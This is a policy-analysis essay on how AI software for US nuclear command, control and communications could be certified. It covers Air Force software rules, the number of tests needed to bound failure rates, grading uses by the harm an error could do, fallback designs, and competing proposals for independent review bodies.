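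The Air Force's nuclear safety design criteria may have changed recently. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reports that more than 80 experts met for three days to rewrite them. The Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) dates the work to June 2025 and says the Air Force expected to publish the new criteria later that year. There is little public evidence on how Russia or China approves comparable software.

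### Why software that learns fits the process badly

The independent team must be able to understand the source code, but reading a trained model's code reveals little about its behaviour. Comparing the files bit by bit would prove that the Air Force had installed the model that passed testing, but wouldn't show how that model would respond to an unfamiliar radar echo.

The Air Force also bans programs that change their own instructions. This would probably exclude a model that keeps learning from radar data while in use, but not one whose parameters engineers freeze after training. Even with its randomness turned down, a frozen model might change its answer if an officer rewords a question or a missile's plume looks slightly brighter. A test of one wording or plume is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to another.

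Frequent updates are a bigger obstacle. Any change to critical software requires a new certification, and the Air Force forbids continuous delivery of that software, the common commercial practice of releasing small changes often. It allows continuous delivery of other software on the same weapon system only if information flows one way, out of the critical software. A frequently updated maintenance tool could therefore receive a missile's status but not send anything back. This arrangement would not work for an AI program that chose the route for a launch order, because its output would have to affect the order.

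Launch software also has an obvious safe state: doing nothing. The Department of the Air Force treats a failure to launch as a reliability problem and usually not a safety problem. A warning system has no such state, because giving no alarm could hide a real attack and raising one could help start a war.

Experts who met in April 2025 found no credible framework for certifying AI in any military system, let alone a nuclear one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025). This finding may be too broad, since classified rules could exist, but the public rules support it, at least for software that advises people and does not control weapons.

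### How many tests are enough

Suppose a program fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a perfect record would occur less than 5% of the time.

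| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6,500 | about 1 in 2,200 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

The third row is roughly the number of potential missile events that Space Force crews track in a month. At that pace, it would take about 38 years to collect three million events. If the developer changed the model every month, each version would have only one month's record, and engineers would need some other reason to believe that earlier results still applied. A single failure would raise the requirement from three million tests to about 4.7 million.

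Even an error rate of one in a million might be too high. With 78,000 events a year, that rate would produce an average of one error every 13 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often officers would catch the error before it reached a president.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Engineers could generate three million simulated attacks by making 10,000 versions of each of 300 scenarios, with slight changes to the weather, the timing and the number of missiles. If the model tends to pass or fail all versions of a scenario together, the evidence is closer to 300 tests than to three million, and the true failure rate could be as high as 1%.

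The tests must resemble real attacks, too. Suppose 99% of possible attacks look like the simulated ones, while the other 1% involve a new missile or a form of jamming that nobody thought of. A model that never failed on the familiar attacks but failed on half of the unfamiliar ones would have an overall failure rate of 0.5%, which is 5,000 times one in a million. Running more simulations of the familiar attacks would never expose this problem. No one can measure how large the unfamiliar group is, because no country has ever detected a large nuclear attack.

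Operators' behavior is also hard to simulate. They may be more alert during a test than on an ordinary night shift, and they know that a mistake in the test will not kill anyone.

Certification has never rested on testing alone. Engineers also inspect code and build in separate safeguards. If two independent programs each pass 3,000 tests, each has a failure rate below about one in 1,000, so both should fail together less than about once in a million cases. Showing this takes 6,000 tests, while showing the same rate for a single program would take three million, which is too many to run. But if the second program fails in a fifth of the cases where the first does, the joint rate could be as high as one in 5,000. The approach therefore needs separate evidence that the programs fail independently.

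### Grading uses by the harm an error could do

The testing required for approval should depend on what would happen if nobody noticed an error, and whether anyone could still undo the result. It would make no sense, for example, to require three million tests of a program that searches maintenance records.

| Use | What an undetected error could do | Could anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance search | A technician visits the wrong silo or misses a fault | Usually, within days |
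| Message routing | A valid order arrives late or never arrives | Only if someone notices in time to resend it |
| Warning fusion | A false attack appears real, or a real one stays hidden | Yes, until someone acts on it |
| Strike recommendation | A president orders a strike that better advice would have prevented | Not after a missile launch |

Hays uses a similar scale, rating predictive maintenance as low risk, message routing as medium, and launch-on-warning assessments by opaque models as high. One of his concerns about routing is that software that reroutes messages around damaged links could accidentally cut out a senior official and leave the decision to whoever remained connected.

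Experts disagree most about early warning. Austin Long puts it among the safer uses. So did some of the 30 people at a February 2025 workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), but they meant older, rule-based programs that combine data streams. Hays rates the risk as high for opaque models that help decide whether to launch on warning. Much of the disagreement disappears once the task is specified, because using AI to sort an operator's list of tracks is much less dangerous than using it to alert the president to an attack.

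A program can also move up the scale even if its code doesn't change. A tool for searching Minuteman records would move up if Strategic Command used its output to tell a president how many missiles he could launch. Approval should therefore cover a particular use by particular people, and a new use should require a new approval.

Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, proposes a firm requirement that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences. She would judge each use by the model's technical weaknesses, its task, and the amount of human control and backup around it. No realistic number of tests could prove that a tool for recommending strikes meets this requirement. Some other uses could meet it by design, for example if a ground radar's report always reached a warning officer, whatever the AI did with it.

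### Fallback, separate channels, logs and updates

Hays wants systems that degrade gracefully, so that the loss of one part does not bring down the rest. In a warning centre, this could mean keeping a conventional display of satellite and radar tracks beside the AI's assessment, so that officers would still have the data if the AI failed.

The fallback also needs enough people to run it. If a filter removes 80% of false tracks and then fails, the crew suddenly faces five times as many false tracks. A commander who had cut the crew because the filter worked well would no longer have a working backup. Crews could test whether they can cope by switching the AI off for a few shifts each year, ideally with little notice and with another site covering the mission.

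Dual phenomenology uses one sensor's report to confirm another's, so the reports need to stay separate. Under the Air Force's navigation rules, a navigation source might not need an independent software check if the weapon combines it with another that works on different physical principles, such as an inertial system and a radar. But the program that combines them would probably need the strictest kind of check. By the same reasoning, AI that merges satellite and radar reports deserves more scrutiny than the software for either sensor, because an error in the AI can affect both reports.

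Hays suggests three independent AI systems, one for daily use and two that stay isolated until an alert. If they disagreed, officers would know not to trust any single answer. However, three models trained on the same simulated attacks could all make the same mistake. The two isolated systems would also have little operating record, and officers would first have to rely on them in a crisis. Models that differ in a known way, for instance one that receives only radar data, would be more useful because officers could tell what a disagreement meant.

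Logs should record the data the model received, its version, its answer and what the officer did next. They cannot help a president who has ten minutes to decide, but they let investigators establish later whether the model, the data or the officer was wrong. Engineers can also run old recordings through a new version before installing it, which partly solves the problem of having to start testing again after each update. If the new version raises far more alarms than the old one on the same recordings, engineers can find out why before any officer uses it.

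Hays also wants operators to be able to return quickly to an earlier version. This would help with a visible problem, such as a sudden jump in false alarms, but not if the model had stopped recognising one type of missile and nobody had noticed.

Freezing a model has drawbacks, since a frozen model cannot be trained on data from a missile that an adversary tests next year, and engineers may find security flaws that need urgent repair. A reasonable compromise would be to allow only a few scheduled updates, test each against old recordings and new cases, and keep the previous version ready. An emergency repair could follow a shorter process if officers stopped relying on the AI until the full tests were complete.

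### Who would do the checking

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for new fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The organisation warns that earlier reviews assumed that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

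*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, offers the Pentagon a more detailed plan. It proposes measuring how often a model generates made-up information when given realistic data, staging cyberattacks on the model, and testing it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a research project to write a menu of specific safety measures.

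| Proposal | Who would do what | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews (Nuclear Threat Initiative) | Each nuclear state would commission independent reviews that include AI | No government is publicly known to have adopted the AI version |
| Risk-assessment framework (Federation of American Scientists) | Pentagon policy offices, Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA and the nuclear weapons agency NNSA would write it; the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would apply it | No public sign of adoption |
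| Certification authority (Hays) | A new body of government and civilian experts would set standards, oversee tests and recertify changed systems | No public sign of adoption |
| Risk thresholds (Saltini) | The European Union would lead talks and fund research; nuclear states would agree on limits | No agreed thresholds |
| AI and NC3 initiative (Institute for Security and Technology) | An executive committee would guide four working groups, which would write recommendations for governments and companies | Privately funded research, not government policy |
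| Firebreaks (European Leadership Network) | The network, the Arms Control Association and a Berkeley laboratory would write the menu, test it in tabletop exercises, then consult experts on other nuclear states | Privately funded research, not government policy |

Fail-safe reviews have the strongest precedent. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. Such reviews also need no treaty, because a country could review its own forces and keep the results secret. But a periodic review might come years after a risky tool entered service, so it cannot replace approval beforehand.

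The framework in the policy memo could start sooner than Hays's authority because it uses existing offices. Its weakness is that Strategic Command would help write the tests, apply them and use the tools that passed. The Air Force does not let a developer verify its own critical software, and the same caution should apply to a command that badly wants a product. The memo also proposes giving DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office a role in the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior body that coordinates the Pentagon and the Energy Department on nuclear weapons. This would add expertise but would not make the testing independent.

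Hays's authority would be more independent if Congress gave it the power to refuse approval. The authority would need staff who understand both AI and nuclear operations and hold high security clearances, and there are probably few such people. A small authority could start with warning and strike planning and leave maintenance tools to the existing offices.

The two research projects are further from a decision, but could supply evidence that the others need. The Institute for Security and Technology wants wargames that test decision-support tools under stress, which would be a better guide to the tools' behaviour than a multiple-choice benchmark. Firebreaks would try its measures on the American system first, so its results may not apply to countries with a different command structure.

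The 2026 defence act requires an assessment framework that could become a basis for nuclear rules, but the framework is not specifically about nuclear command. The workshop participants knew of no American guidance or measures for deciding where AI belongs in NC3.

### The risk of waiting

Officers who want AI sooner can fairly reply that the existing systems are dangerous too. In 2010 a badly seated circuit card cut off contact with 50 missiles, and warning crews still sort through large numbers of false tracks. If a better filter for those tracks takes five years to approve, crews have to use the existing one until then. Hays calls the modernisation of NC3 long overdue.

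Suppose an old program causes one serious error every 10 years and its replacement would cause one every 50. Delaying the replacement by two years would then add 0.16 expected errors, which an official who counts only the new program's risks will miss. But if tests so far have not ruled out that the replacement would cause one serious error a year, installing it immediately could be much worse than waiting.

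Running both programs side by side would reduce the uncertainty. The crew would keep relying on the old one while engineers recorded the new one's output. After a year, the engineers could compare the two on about 78,000 events. This would be good evidence about clutter and ordinary launches, though it could not show how either program would perform in a nuclear attack.

Age is often a reason to replace equipment, but the replacement does not have to include AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, workshop participants thought much of the American system was not modern enough to run AI in operations. They saw this as a chance to settle the rules before engineers finish the new designs. They also wanted officials to compare each AI proposal with simpler changes, including changes in doctrine, that might achieve the same result.
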